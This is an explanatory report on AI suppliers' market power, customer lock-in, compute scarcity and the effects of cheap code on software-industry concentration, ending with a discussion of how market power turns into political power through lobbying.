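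Falling prices do not prove that AI suppliers are losing market power, because their costs have fallen too. *AI Value Capture*, a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Nishball, Patel and Cheang 2026), estimates that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38 percent to over 70 percent within a few months. If a supplier cuts its price for the same tokens from $1 to 20 cents while its cost falls from 62 cents to 6 cents, the price has fallen by 80 percent but the markup (price divided by cost) has doubled. Anthropic's accounts also suggest a high markup, since answering requests cost about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic spent most of the other 85 cents on research, so the markup overstates its profit, as it does at Salesforce.

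Customers switch AI models and buy from more than one supplier. Among Ramp customers, 56.8 percent pay for AI, and the shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4 percent, so at least half of those that pay for AI pay both companies. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) describes earlier Ramp data in which firms changed models as quality, prices and data rules changed. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) also finds businesses using several suppliers at once, and little sign so far of the network effects and data advantages that helped a few firms take over search and social media. Some of these researchers have advised Microsoft, and Farronato has since joined an advisory council at Anthropic.

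Customers pay more for a model they think is better. Anthropic's tokens cost the most in July 2026, yet it earned more than any competitor, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic is the 'Apple of AI'*. Its revenue grew by 47 percent between the second and third quarters, which was slower than before. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links the slowdown partly to disappointing Claude releases and a strong model from OpenAI. A supplier with the best model can evidently charge well above its running costs. But it has market power only if it can do so for a long time, and no supplier has yet held the lead for long.

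### Open-weight models

Companies can also use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Many hosting companies can offer the same model, so it comes closest to the identical products that the Bertrand argument assumes. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of Menlo Ventures' report, puts the average price of open models at $0.13 per million tokens, compared with about $0.70 for closed models. In the year to September 2026, open models' share of American companies' token use rose from 11 to 19 percent, while their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 percent. The low price explains nearly all of the gap between the two shares, since at those prices 19 percent of tokens would account for about 4 percent of spending.

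Chinese models receive 89 percent of that spending. Moonshot AI's Kimi has 61 percent, DeepSeek 15 percent and Zhipu's GLM 11 percent, while Meta's Llama has 7 percent. A report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees, which The Record covered in November 2026, names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor among companies that have adopted Chinese models. Cursor's maker could therefore switch to those models if Anthropic restricted its access to Claude, as it did with Windsurf. The chairs consider the models a security risk that would take years to remove, and want to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

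Nishball and colleagues think open models put very little pressure on the price of the best closed ones, because they are noticeably worse at real office work. In spring 2026 the open model Kimi K2.6 had list prices of $0.95 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Claude Opus, yet businesses kept buying Opus. But the price gap limits what closed suppliers can charge for easier work, such as answering customers' routine questions. Kharazian finds that customer support teams' share of AI spending among Ramp's customers rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October, and expects these teams to prefer cheap, fast models. A broad American ban on Chinese models would remove most of this limit on prices, since no American open model is widely used.

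### Moving into applications

Narayanan and Kapur calculate that investors are putting $4 trillion to $8 trillion into AI infrastructure. At a net margin of 5 percent, the industry would need yearly revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion to recover that in five years, and the upper figure is about a quarter of the world's economic output. They think a supplier could avoid such thin margins either by winning a near-monopoly or by selling products built on its models that customers find harder to replace than the models themselves.

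Narayanan and Kapur consider a monopoly unlikely, because it would take a sudden leap in ability that rivals could not follow. The most plausible cause of such a leap is AI that speeds up its maker's own research. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warns that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Mowshowitz reads the filing as also conceding that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this kind of self-improvement. The suppliers are therefore planning for the scenario that Narayanan and Kapur dismiss. If several suppliers speed up at about the same time, the best models could improve much faster without any one company pulling far ahead.

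AI companies are already well into their move into products. Menlo Ventures estimates that annual revenue from their own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion within a year, giving them about 70 percent of the market for AI coding tools. Independent coding tools still nearly tripled their revenue to $10 billion, so the AI companies' entry has not yet driven them out. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* that in November 2026 Anthropic introduced applications that compete with Google's and Microsoft's.

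Older software vendors have done better outside coding. They receive 91 percent of AI spending in IT, 88 percent in data science and 68 percent in human resources, and are gaining share in all three. This is probably partly because their systems already hold the records these tasks need, while code sits in ordinary files that any agent can read.

The top rung of Narayanan and Kapur's ladder is "digital workers", agents that join a team and take on its tasks. They cite Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026, as perhaps the first example from a major AI company. Suppliers of digital workers compete for companies' wage budgets, which are far larger than their software budgets. A digital worker would also learn how a company works from everyone it deals with, and Narayanan and Kapur fear it could become an employee that "effectively cannot be fired".

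### What could tie customers to an AI supplier

Narayanan and Kapur describe four forms of lock-in. Most exist only in part.

| Form | How it works | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | The supplier's product holds the customer's documents, instructions, past conversations and workflows | OpenAI's company knowledge feature, Anthropic's Claude Cowork |
| Ecosystem | Other developers build on the platform, or the model learns from customers' data | OpenAI's GPT Store, which failed, and Claude plugins, which few customers would miss |
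| Commercial | Long contracts, minimum spending, bundles with other software | Discounts for multi-year deals, Copilot in Microsoft 365, Gemini in Google Workspace |
| Behavioural | Staff lose skills, get used to one supplier's tools or grow attached to a model | Protests when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o |

AI suppliers are most deeply embedded in their customers' work in coding. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that Claude Code is so deeply built into companies' systems for testing and releasing software that a better rival model would not displace it. Marshall's survey suggests that some suppliers are much more deeply embedded than others. Of the 75 companies that used OpenAI's agent tools, 69 percent made them their main platform, compared with 38 percent of the 45 that used Anthropic's. The samples are small, but companies can evidently spend heavily on a model without building their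 work around the supplier's platform.

If the supplier allows the export, a rival's agent could copy instructions and documents out of an embedded product, as agents already do with other business records. It could copy what a digital worker has learned from colleagues only if the worker keeps a readable record of it. Most business data also remains with vendors such as Salesforce, Workday and SAP, which restrict outside agents for their own reasons.

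Contracts have so far done little to lock in customers. Kahn reports that Anthropic offers cheaper tokens to businesses that sign multi-year contracts they cannot cancel, and at the end of June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to deliver. That is less than the $11.6 billion it earned in the second quarter alone. Rijo reports that Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing, so it depends on its customers far more than they are bound to it. A few of those customers also have a lot of bargaining power. Kharazian finds that 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers, and Sacra reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supply about a quarter of its sales. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises buyers to resist long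 contracts and use several models.

Bundling could tie customers more tightly to a supplier, but it mainly helps Microsoft and Google. A business that already pays for Office may see Copilot as nearly free, much as employers saw Teams. Anthropic and OpenAI have no office suite of that size to add their models to.

People can become attached to a model's manner, as some did with GPT-4o. After users protested its removal in August 2025, OpenAI restored it within days. The company withdrew it again in February 2026, when it said only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day. Buyers may become more strongly tied to a supplier when they cannot judge the quality of its work, as with advice or difficult writing. Economists call such work a credence good, and its buyers tend to stay with a supplier they trust even when switching is free.

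On ecosystem lock-in, Narayanan and Kapur worry most about models that learn from customers' private data and methods. Companies have mostly refused to allow this. But one firm in each industry might agree in return for a discount, and its competitors would then be using a model that had learned the industry's methods from that firm.

### Chips, data centres and power

Nishball and colleagues do not expect competition to push prices down to cost, because no supplier has enough computing power to serve everyone. Suppose customers want 100 units a day and would pay up to $1 for each, and each unit costs 20 cents to supply. If two suppliers can produce only 40 units each, both can sell everything they make at $1, so neither gains by undercutting the other. If each could produce 100, they would undercut each other and push the price down toward 20 cents.

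In May 2026 Nishball and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected orders for the most advanced chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, to exceed its capacity in the second half of the year. Factories for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, were running at over 90 percent of capacity, and memory prices had risen sixfold in a year. SemiAnalysis spends heavily on Claude and sells research to investors in AI. Narayanan and Kapur call the scarcity temporary. They compare it to the railways and to the telephone industry of the late 1990s, where builders eventually added so much capacity that prices collapsed.

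Later evidence gives some support to both. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing power rented at short notice, which cost much more than power under its long contracts, so capacity was still scarce. This contributed to an operating loss of $567 million, while SemiAnalysis had forecast a profit of more than $1 billion. Without a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion, which is closer to the forecast. In October, however, Ramp's customers paid 21 percent less per token than a month earlier, and their total AI spending grew by only 1.65 percent.

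Epoch AI estimates in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026) that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and it expects growth to slow. Menlo Ventures estimates that business spending on AI grew 5.4-fold over roughly the same period. Token prices fell, so token use must have grown faster than spending.

Electricity supply will probably take longer than chip supply to catch up with demand. The International Energy Agency projects that data centres will double their power use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, November 2026). It expects grid connection delays and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging to hold data centres back. The scarcity could therefore last several years without being permanent.

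Scarce computing power does not necessarily benefit the companies that sell AI models. The OECD reports that Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for AI processors in 2023, and three companies had 74 percent of cloud computing. Nishball and colleagues were surprised that Nvidia and TSMC had barely raised their prices, so both could still raise them further. Anthropic rents most of its computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell their own AI. If capacity stays scarce, these companies can charge more for it, and if it becomes plentiful, sellers of tokens face stronger competition.

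Of the three leading suppliers, only Google both designs its own AI chips and owns its data centres. Its share of API spending still fell from 21 to 9 percent, so controlling its chips has not been enough to keep customers.

### A rule against unreasonable discrimination

Brookings supports a proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research centre, to ban AI suppliers from discriminating unreasonably between customers in similar situations. Anthropic could still sell Claude Code, but it would need a good reason to cut off one coding app while supplying similar ones, or to give a rival slower service. Brookings prefers this to keeping AI suppliers out of applications altogether, because users benefit from the suppliers' skills.

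The rule would be hard to apply. Anthropic could argue that Windsurf was no longer in a similar situation to an independent app once OpenAI was about to buy it. A supplier short of computing power also has to turn some customers away, and Kaplan gave such a shortage as one reason for the Windsurf decision. A regulator would have to work out whether the shortage was the real reason.

A rule that all outside customers be treated alike also leaves the AI supplier free to undercut them on price. Suppose an app maker pays $100 a month in tokens for each heavy user, and those tokens cost the supplier $15 to produce. The supplier can charge every app maker the same $100 and sell its own app for $90. It still makes $75 per user, while the app makers lose money at that price. To prevent this, the rule would have to make the supplier charge its own app the token price that others pay, and regulators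 would need to see its internal accounts.

Current American law doesn't require any of this. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court held that even a monopolist generally has no duty to deal with its competitors, partly because forced sharing can discourage investment. Antitrust law also generally doesn't stop a company from favouring its own products in the way the proposal would forbid. Congress considered a law against such favouritism by large platforms in 2022 but did not pass it. In March 2026, Brookings thought a similar law was unlikely, but that was before Democrats won both houses of Congress in November.

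App makers also have less need of the Vanderbilt rule while they can switch to another supplier or an open-weight model. Narayanan and Kapur would introduce common technical standards and a right for customers to take their data and agents' memory elsewhere while customers can still switch. These measures would help every customer, whereas the Vanderbilt rule mainly protects those that compete with their supplier. The OECD warns that acting early can hamper innovation, but that waiting may leave a few companies too entrenched to dislodge.

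## Which firms gain, which lose, and what happens to market concentration

A rival with a free, legal copy of Smallpdf's programs could take many of its customers, but a rival with a copy of Visa's would still need banks to issue its cards and shops to accept them. The table applies this free-copy test to eight companies. Its third column shows how each company's market power is likely to change, which can shrink even while sales grow.

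| Company | What a rival with a free copy would lack | Likely direction | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpdf, PDF tools | A familiar name and a high place in search results | Down sharply | Subscribers keep paying even though they know of good free tools |
| Adobe, creative suite | Users' training, and files that clients exchange | Down for occasional users, steady for professionals | A cheap program opens complicated Photoshop files without errors |
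| Salesforce, system of record | Customers' records and integrations, sales staff | Down somewhat, through lower prices at renewal | Large customers regularly leave within months, or stop asking for discounts |
| Visa, payment network | Banks that issue its cards and shops that accept them | Steady | A government makes banks join a cheaper network |
| Instagram, social network | The people its users follow | Steady | Users win a legal right to read and post through agents |
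| Walmart, retailer | Stores and warehouses close together, and enough orders to fill its trucks | Steady or up | Drones make small numbers of deliveries cheap |
| Epic, hospital records | Trained hospital staff, certification, pooled patient data | Steady | Several large hospitals change systems quickly without disrupting care |
| Bruno, a small maker of tools for programmers | Very little, since its code is already open | Low, and likely to stay low | Many companies pay for its support or team features |

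Visa could lose business to payment systems that governments require banks to offer. Brazil's central bank launched one called Pix in 2020 and made the larger banks join, which a start-up with the same software could not have done. By 2024 Brazilians were making more payments with Pix than with credit and debit cards combined.

Bruno can use agents to add features cheaply, but so can its main rival Postman and anyone who wants to start a third product. Bruno will probably find it easier to gain users than to raise prices.

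Salesforce's prospects are the least certain. When it reported results on December 2, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, called the seats that customers buy for their staff "durable" and said the company had lengthened contracts in every segment (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*). Customers on longer contracts have fewer chances to leave, so their staying is weaker evidence of what they would do at renewal. Salesforce also introduced a plug-in that lets staff look up customers and update sales records through ChatGPT. The records and permissions stay with Salesforce, but staff who never open Salesforce itself would have less to relearn if their employer switched.

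### What investors did

In early 2026 investors sold software shares because they feared AI would make many programs obsolete. Henriques (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, puts the loss at about $2 trillion over a year. By late August Salesforce's shares were down about 20 percent for the year and 40 percent from their peak. Henriques thinks investors overreacted, because AI agents need the customer records that Salesforce holds. Salesforce's own agent product was bringing in $1.5 billion a year in recurring revenue a year and a half after its launch, up from $100 million.

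Some shares recovered in the autumn. On October 22 Adobe rose 5 percent and Salesforce 3 percent on a day when large technology companies fell (Moadel, *Adobe Jumps 5% as Beaten-Down Software Names Rebound Despite Risk-Off Day*, 2026). A week later ServiceNow lost more than a quarter of its value in one session after publishing its results (24/7 Wall St., *ServiceNow (NOW) Leads the Session's Decliners With a 26.53% Drop*, 2026). By November 17 the loss had reached 38 percent, or about $59 billion (Phillips, *ServiceNow Has Lost About $59 Billion in Value in 14 Trading Days*, 2026). That day a fund that tracks software shares fell to its lowest level in more than three months (每日经济新闻, *美国软件公司股价下跌，赛富时下跌5.7%*, 2026).

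AktienCheck's *Salesforce Aktie* (2026) puts the fall in ServiceNow's share price since January at almost 43 percent. Just before the October report, the shares were within about a tenth of their January price, so most of the fall came after it.

Neither ServiceNow nor Salesforce had reported shrinking sales.

| Company | Revenue growth, latest quarter | Company's forecast for the next quarter | Share price reaction |
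|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow, October | 20.5% | Growth in contracted revenue slows from 20.5% to 18.5% | Down 26.5% in a day |
| Salesforce, December | 13% | Revenue growth slows to 8–10% | Down more than 10% after hours |

Share prices react this strongly because they depend on profits many years ahead. In the simplest formula, a share is worth next year's profit divided by the return investors require minus the profit growth they expect. If investors require a 10 percent return and expect profits to grow 6 percent a year forever, they pay $25 for each dollar of next year's profit. If they then expect only 4 percent growth, they pay $16.67, a third less, even if the company has lost no customers.

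Investors can also lower their expectations for reasons unrelated to cheap code. ServiceNow earned slightly less than analysts expected, mainly because its interest income fell and buying the security company Armis added to its debt costs, according to 钛媒体's *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌*. Salesforce's slowdown partly reflects its acquisitions. In November 2025 it bought Informatica, a data-management company with about $1.6 billion in annual revenue. Informatica probably supplied about four of Salesforce's 13 points of growth, but it will add much less to the next year-over-year comparison because Salesforce already owned it for most of the same quarter a year earlier. Newer purchases will add some growth back.

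MarketWatch's *Salesforce earnings will give a status check* (2026) lists other causes of the autumn's instability, including turmoil at the chipmaker Nvidia, doubts about how companies will finance AI, and the Democrats' midterm victories. It also quotes an analyst who says investors used to see AI as a threat to security companies but now see those companies as essential to using AI.

Even if AI caused a fall in software vendors' share prices, that would not show that rivals had copied their products. Many vendors charge for each employee who uses the product. If a customer uses AI to run its call centre with 60 people instead of 100, it needs 40 fewer seats even if no competing program exists. Investors would mark the vendor down just as if it had lost those seats to a clone. Share prices also leave out private companies such as Epic.

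### What Morningstar's analysts did

The investment research firm Morningstar rates companies by their economic moat, its term for an advantage that lets a company earn unusually high returns for a long time. A wide rating means that analysts expect such returns for at least 20 years, and a narrow one at least 10. Morningstar's *AI isn't an economic moat killer, but it will disrupt industries* reconsiders 132 companies that its analysts thought AI could disrupt.

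| Outcome | Companies |
|---|---|
| Wide rating cut to narrow | 20 |
| Wide rating removed altogether | 2 |
| Narrow rating cut | 18 |
| Narrow rating raised to wide | 2 |
| No change | 90 |

The two upgrades went to Cloudflare and CrowdStrike, which Morningstar credits with network effects and with data and scale advantages from their networks. Payroll services, IT services and enterprise software came under the most pressure. Nearly half of the 40 downgraded companies had relied on switching costs. Companies with network effects had the lowest rate of downgrades, and Morningstar cites payment networks, exchanges and the travel site Booking as examples that held up.

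These results largely agree with the verdicts on Visa and Salesforce, but they are not independent confirmation. Morningstar scored companies using its own framework for judging AI threats. If its analysts already believed that AI threatens switching costs more than networks, the scores would reflect that belief. A cut from wide to narrow means only that the analysts are less sure about the second decade. Morningstar notes that many of the downgraded companies still have large user bases and popular products.

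Analysts may cut a firm's rating for reasons other than the risk of copying, as payroll shows. Customers have good reason not to build their own payroll systems, because mistakes are expensive. But payroll firms usually charge for each employee they pay, so analysts who expect customers to employ fewer people have a reason to cut the rating.

### AI hiring, concentration and markups

Economists can measure how sales and prices have changed so far, but they cannot yet isolate the effect of cheap code. In the most direct American study, Firooz and colleagues track AI using job advertisements that cover 60 to 70 percent of US vacancies. The share in which employers asked for AI skills rose from about 0.5 percent in 2010 to more than 2.5 percent in 2025. The study compares the rise in this share in each industry with changes in concentration and markups among publicly listed companies, controlling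 for the industry's sector, size and wages.

The table gives the change associated with a one-standard-deviation larger rise in AI hiring, roughly the difference between a typical industry and one where AI hiring grew clearly faster.

| Outcome | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Top firm's share of sales | +8.1 percentage points | +0.1 points |
| HHI | +30% | +0.6% |
| Markup | +5.3% | +4.2% |

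The link with concentration disappeared after 2019. The margin of error for the later HHI figure is about −7 to +9 percent, which rules out a link as strong as the earlier one. The link with markups persisted, though it was only weakly significant in the first period. These are all correlations, and growing industries with high markups may be better able to afford AI specialists.

To explain the change, Firooz and colleagues built a model in which AI first raises concentration and then lowers it.

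1. Firms differ in productivity. The most productive are the largest, and their customers are less sensitive to price, so they charge higher markups.
2. A firm must pay a fixed cost to start using AI. Only firms above a certain productivity find this worthwhile, so the large ones start first.
3. When AI gets better or cheaper, the firms that already use it cut their costs and gain market share. Firooz and colleagues call this the AI-usage channel.
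4. Cheaper AI also persuades some smaller firms to start using it, and they win back part of that share. This is the AI-adoption channel.

While few firms use AI, the usage channel is stronger and concentration rises. Once about 15 percent use it, the adoption channel becomes stronger and concentration falls. Concentration also rises and then falls if the fixed cost of starting to use AI drops, although that works mostly through new adopters. The first new adopters are among the largest 10 percent of firms, so they add to concentration, and smaller firms adopt only later.

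If AI gets cheaper, the average markup keeps rising because firms that use AI pass on only part of their savings to customers. If the cost of starting to use AI falls instead, the average markup eventually declines as smaller firms with lower markups grow. Actual markups have consistently risen with AI hiring, so Firooz and colleagues infer that cheaper and better AI has mattered more than lower adoption costs.

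In the model, consumers can gain even when markups rise. A subsidy of about 3 percent on AI users' revenue could raise welfare by up to 0.35 percent of consumption. The subsidy increases the average markup, but also makes firms more productive and reduces the largest firms' share of sales.

Firooz and colleagues label the paper an incomplete draft, and its forecast of falling concentration is fragile. In their model, which is set to resemble the US economy, 15.2 percent of firms use AI, almost exactly at the top of the hump. A modest change in the assumptions could move the peak to 20 or 25 percent.

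The model also describes AI use in general. It fixes the number of goods-producing firms and lets new firms enter only as AI suppliers. It therefore cannot show what happens when cheap code lets a newcomer start a software company, which is the main way cheap code is supposed to weaken incumbents. The data have a similar gap because they cover only listed companies, which leaves out a three-person start-up that takes customers from Smallpdf.

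### Adoption by large and small firms

The share of US businesses using AI has risen from about 18 percent last winter to a quarter, and is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). If the model of Firooz and colleagues is right, market concentration should now be falling, most clearly in industries like software, but no published figures yet show whether it is.

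Large firms are still pulling ahead, however. *SME AI adoption gap widens*, from the International Council for Small Business, gives the share of firms using AI in OECD member economies.

| Firm size | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 7.0% | 17.5% |
| Medium | 13.6% | 29.5% |
| Large | 30.4% | 52.1% |

The gap in AI use between large and small firms grew from 23 to 35 percentage points, although large firms were at first about four times as likely as small firms to use AI and later about three times as likely. In Firooz and colleagues' model, every firm above a certain size already uses AI, so the next adopters are always smaller. But nearly half of large firms had not adopted AI by 2025. If many of them adopt it next, concentration could keep rising for longer than the model predicts.

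Larger firms and younger ones lead in using AI in the euro area, especially firms founded around or after late 2022, according to a study reported in Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026). Young firms have no old systems to adapt, which fits He and colleagues' finding that AI raised output most in new repositories.

The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (Calligaris and colleagues, 2026), which uses several sets of company data, found no significant increase in market power among firms that adopted older, non-generative AI. Its evidence on generative AI is only descriptive, and suggests opportunities for smaller firms and advantages for firms with stronger existing capabilities. Firms that patent AI inventions raised their markups faster, particularly in information and communication technology. Industries where a few firms do most of the AI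 innovation also tend to have more concentrated sales.

This is compatible with the American finding that markups rise with AI hiring, because a company that advertises for machine-learning engineers is more likely to be building AI than one that buys a subscription for its accounts department. Both studies are consistent with market power going to firms that develop AI, while firms that only use it gain little. Coding agents are generative AI that nearly any firm can buy, so they belong to the part of the OECD study with the weakest evidence.

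### Whether new software firms are appearing

Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026) reports that US applications to start one-person firms have risen by more than 20 percent since early 2025, while those for firms likely to hire have stayed roughly flat. Nearly half of the growth came from industries that use AI heavily. But some of it came from people who sell on sites such as Etsy and eBay and registered because tax rules changed.

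*Firm Entry and AI Exposure* (Gallacher 2026) compares 19 US sectors by how much of their work AI can affect, using an index from before ChatGPT.

| Sector, from most to least exposed | Monthly applications, October 2022 | March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 18,100 | 19,300 | +7% |
| Professional and technical services | 52,600 | 76,700 | +46% |
| Information | 8,200 | 11,400 | +38% |
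| Construction | 42,900 | 46,000 | +7% |

On average, more exposed sectors grew faster, and the difference has been statistically significant in every month since May 2024. Finance is a clear exception, perhaps partly because of its licences and capital requirements. Gallacher cannot rule out other trends within sectors and calls the results preliminary.

A business application also may not lead to a new competitor. Applications from founders who plan to pay wages have fallen across the economy since 2022. By Gallacher's estimates, a sector as exposed to AI as information would have had roughly 15 percent fewer of them in March 2026 than before ChatGPT, a smaller fall than elsewhere. The Richmond Fed (2026) notes that new workplaces have historically followed applications closely, but its figures for new workplaces end in mid-2025.

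*AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses Chinese company registrations to compare neighbouring areas of about five square kilometres in the same city, some with AI patents from the 2010s and some without. After ChatGPT came out, the areas with AI patents gained about five more new firms per quarter than the others, or 51,000 in total, equal to 6 percent of all new Chinese firms. All of the increase came from firms with less than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) of registered capital, while larger firms entered less often. More of the founders were new to business, and they started with fewer partners.

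Cai and colleagues found that more small firms registered, and they conclude that generative AI promotes competition. Their data do not establish that conclusion because they do not include sales, prices or the incumbents' market shares. The records also end in 2024, before capable coding agents were available. Growth was strongest among businesses that use AI, including shops and business services, so software firms do not account for most of it.

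Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2025), in *Prompted to Start*, found 20 percent more start-up formation in industries more exposed to generative AI, with a growing share of the start-ups selling new AI products. The evidence closest to small software products comes from Product Hunt, where makers present new technology products and visitors vote for them. Kim and Kang, in *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists*, analysed more than 160,000 launches there. Launches increased sharply after ChatGPT's release, mostly because of people working alone, but teams still dominated the top of the rankings.

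No published study appears to count the small software companies started since coding agents arrived, track how many found paying customers, and measure how much business they took from incumbents. Official statistics will not fill this gap soon. The US Economic Census, which measures concentration by industry, covers only years ending in 2 and 7, so its first figures for a year after coding agents arrived will be for 2027.

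### One industry, many markets

Even good industry figures could mislead, because customers do not choose between a payroll program and a photo editor. Suppose software consists of ten equally large product markets, each with a single specialist vendor. Cheap code then allows two large vendors to copy all ten products, and in every market each wins 40 percent of sales while the specialist keeps 20 percent. Alternatively, the two large vendors buy five specialists each instead of copying their products.

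| Situation | HHI in each product market | HHI of the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists, one per market | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Two large vendors copy every product | 3,600 | 3,240 |
| Two large vendors buy five specialists each | 10,000 | 5,000 |

Industry concentration rises whether the large vendors copy or buy. If they copy, customers gain two new suppliers for each product and should pay less, whereas buying leaves every customer with only one supplier.

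Anthropic has introduced applications that compete with Microsoft's and Google's. Salesforce, in its latest quarter, completed its purchase of the customer-service company Fin for $3.6 billion and agreed to buy Braze for about $5.6 billion and Cresta for $2.7 billion. The three deals together cost about twice what Salesforce spent on research and development in its last full year. Salesforce would have had little reason to pay so much if it could have got everything it needed by having agents write code. Calligaris and colleagues find that large incumbents frequently buy AI start-ups, so a rise in the number of new firms may do little for competition if the most successful ones are soon sold to the companies they were challenging.

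## From market concentration to concentration of power

Market power becomes political power when a company can get governments to act in its favour, or make it too damaging for them to act against it. A maker of luxury handbags can keep its prices far above its costs for decades without having any say over the law. Profits help a company gain political power because they pay for lobbyists. A company also has more leverage if governments cannot do without its product, and it can act more freely if its plans need the cooperation of few employees.

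### Where the profits go

Suppose a million small shops each need an ordering program and a delivery network. A hundred equally large vendors sell the programs, and two companies own the networks. Serving one shop for a month costs a program vendor $20 and a network owner $30. Coding agents then cut the vendor's cost to $10, a hundred more vendors enter, and competition pushes the program's price down to $11.

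| Per month | Before | After, network owners raise their price | After, network owners compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a program | $40 | $11 | $11 |
| Price of the network | $50 | $70 | $50 |
| Shops' total bill | $90 million | $81 million | $61 million |
| Profit of all software vendors | $20 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Profit of the two network owners | $20 million | $40 million | $20 million |
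| Network owners' share of the profit | 50% | 98% | 95% |
| HHI of the software industry | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The shops were already paying $90 for both, so the network owners can charge $20 more and the shops' total bill will still be lower. The owners then gain about as much as the software vendors lose. If the owners compete for customers instead, the shops get the whole benefit of cheaper software.

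Software becomes less concentrated in both cases, while two companies end up with nearly all the profit. Concentration can therefore fall inside the software industry even as it rises across the economy. But the share of profit is a poor measure of power, because it reaches 95 percent even when the network owners earn no more than before.

History partly supports both cases. Narayanan and Kapur looked at six industries that needed huge investment and found that four of them, including railways and airlines, mostly lost the gains to the businesses that used them. Cloud computing kept high margins by making it hard for customers to leave, and chip manufacturing kept them because TSMC has almost no rivals in advanced chips.

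### Governments that depend on a few suppliers

A supplier that withdraws a hospital's records system does far more harm than a handbag maker that refuses to sell, because the hospital can no longer treat patients safely. Nearly every British public body relies on large American cloud companies, as Stan (2026) reports in *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk*. In *Rewiring the state* (June 2026), the cross-party Science, Innovation and Technology Committee of MPs called the government "worryingly comfortable" with its dependence on a few technology companies.

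The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's most worrying example is Palantir, an American data company that runs a platform for the National Health Service. In *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026), the MPs say they want the government to use a break clause in 2027, then build a replacement in-house or find a British supplier. Coding agents make the in-house option cheaper, but the MPs also found that the public sector has too few people with the right skills, runs on outdated systems and does not know how much it spends on digital projects. Agents can help rewrite old systems, but the government still needs staff who are accountable for patients' records.

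Dependence on a supplier also gives power to whoever can give the supplier orders. After the United States imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in 2025, he lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft said it had not cut off the court itself. Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, a German collection of open-source software. The court did not need coding agents to switch, because free office programs already existed, but it had lacked a strong enough reason to go through the trouble.

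Governments can also put pressure on suppliers. In March 2026 Brookings noted that the US Defense Department was considering dropping Anthropic, its preferred AI supplier, after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use of its models. The department had alternatives because OpenAI and Google sold models of similar quality. Few public bodies have such alternatives to the system that holds their records.

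### Firm size and lobbying

The American lawyer Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, suggested in 1914 that firms with market power would also seek political power. *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) gives a reason. In its model, firms first lobby a regulator and then compete by choosing quantities. The price is A + R − Q, where A is the size of the market, Q is the total quantity sold, and R is how far the rules favour the firms already in the market, for example by keeping out a competing product. Each unit costs 1 to supply.

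With N equal firms, each earns ((A − 1 + R)/(N + 1))² million dollars. In this example, A is 11 and lobbying could raise R from 0 to 1.

| Firms | Gain to each firm | Gain to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.17 million | $1.74 million |
| 2 | $2.33 million | $4.67 million |
| 1 | $5.25 million | $5.25 million |

A monopolist keeps everything it gains from lobbying, whereas ten rival firms compete away much of the gain, and each would rather let the others pay the lobbyists. If cheap code splits a software market among many vendors, they should therefore have less reason to lobby, while the owner of a scarce network has as much reason as before.

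Cowgill and colleagues tested the idea using mergers, which suddenly make a market more concentrated. They matched companies registered with the US securities regulator to records of lobbying and campaign contributions from 1999 to 2017. They compared merging firms before and after the merger, adjusting for other trends, and separately used economy-wide merger waves, which affected some firms more than others.

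The average merger was followed by $70,000 to $180,000 more lobbying spending per half-year, a rise of 15 to 35 percent. The increase was larger when the merging firms were large or belonged to the same industry. Trade associations also lobbied more. The evidence on campaign contributions was weaker. Mergers also made firms more likely to set up their first in-house lobbying team, and firms with such a team lobbied in 87 percent of later periods.

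Cowgill and colleagues checked whether firms had lobbied to get the merger approved, and found little sign that lobbying rose before it. They also found no rise in the political risks that managers and analysts discussed on earnings calls, so the firms were probably not just defending themselves against new critics.

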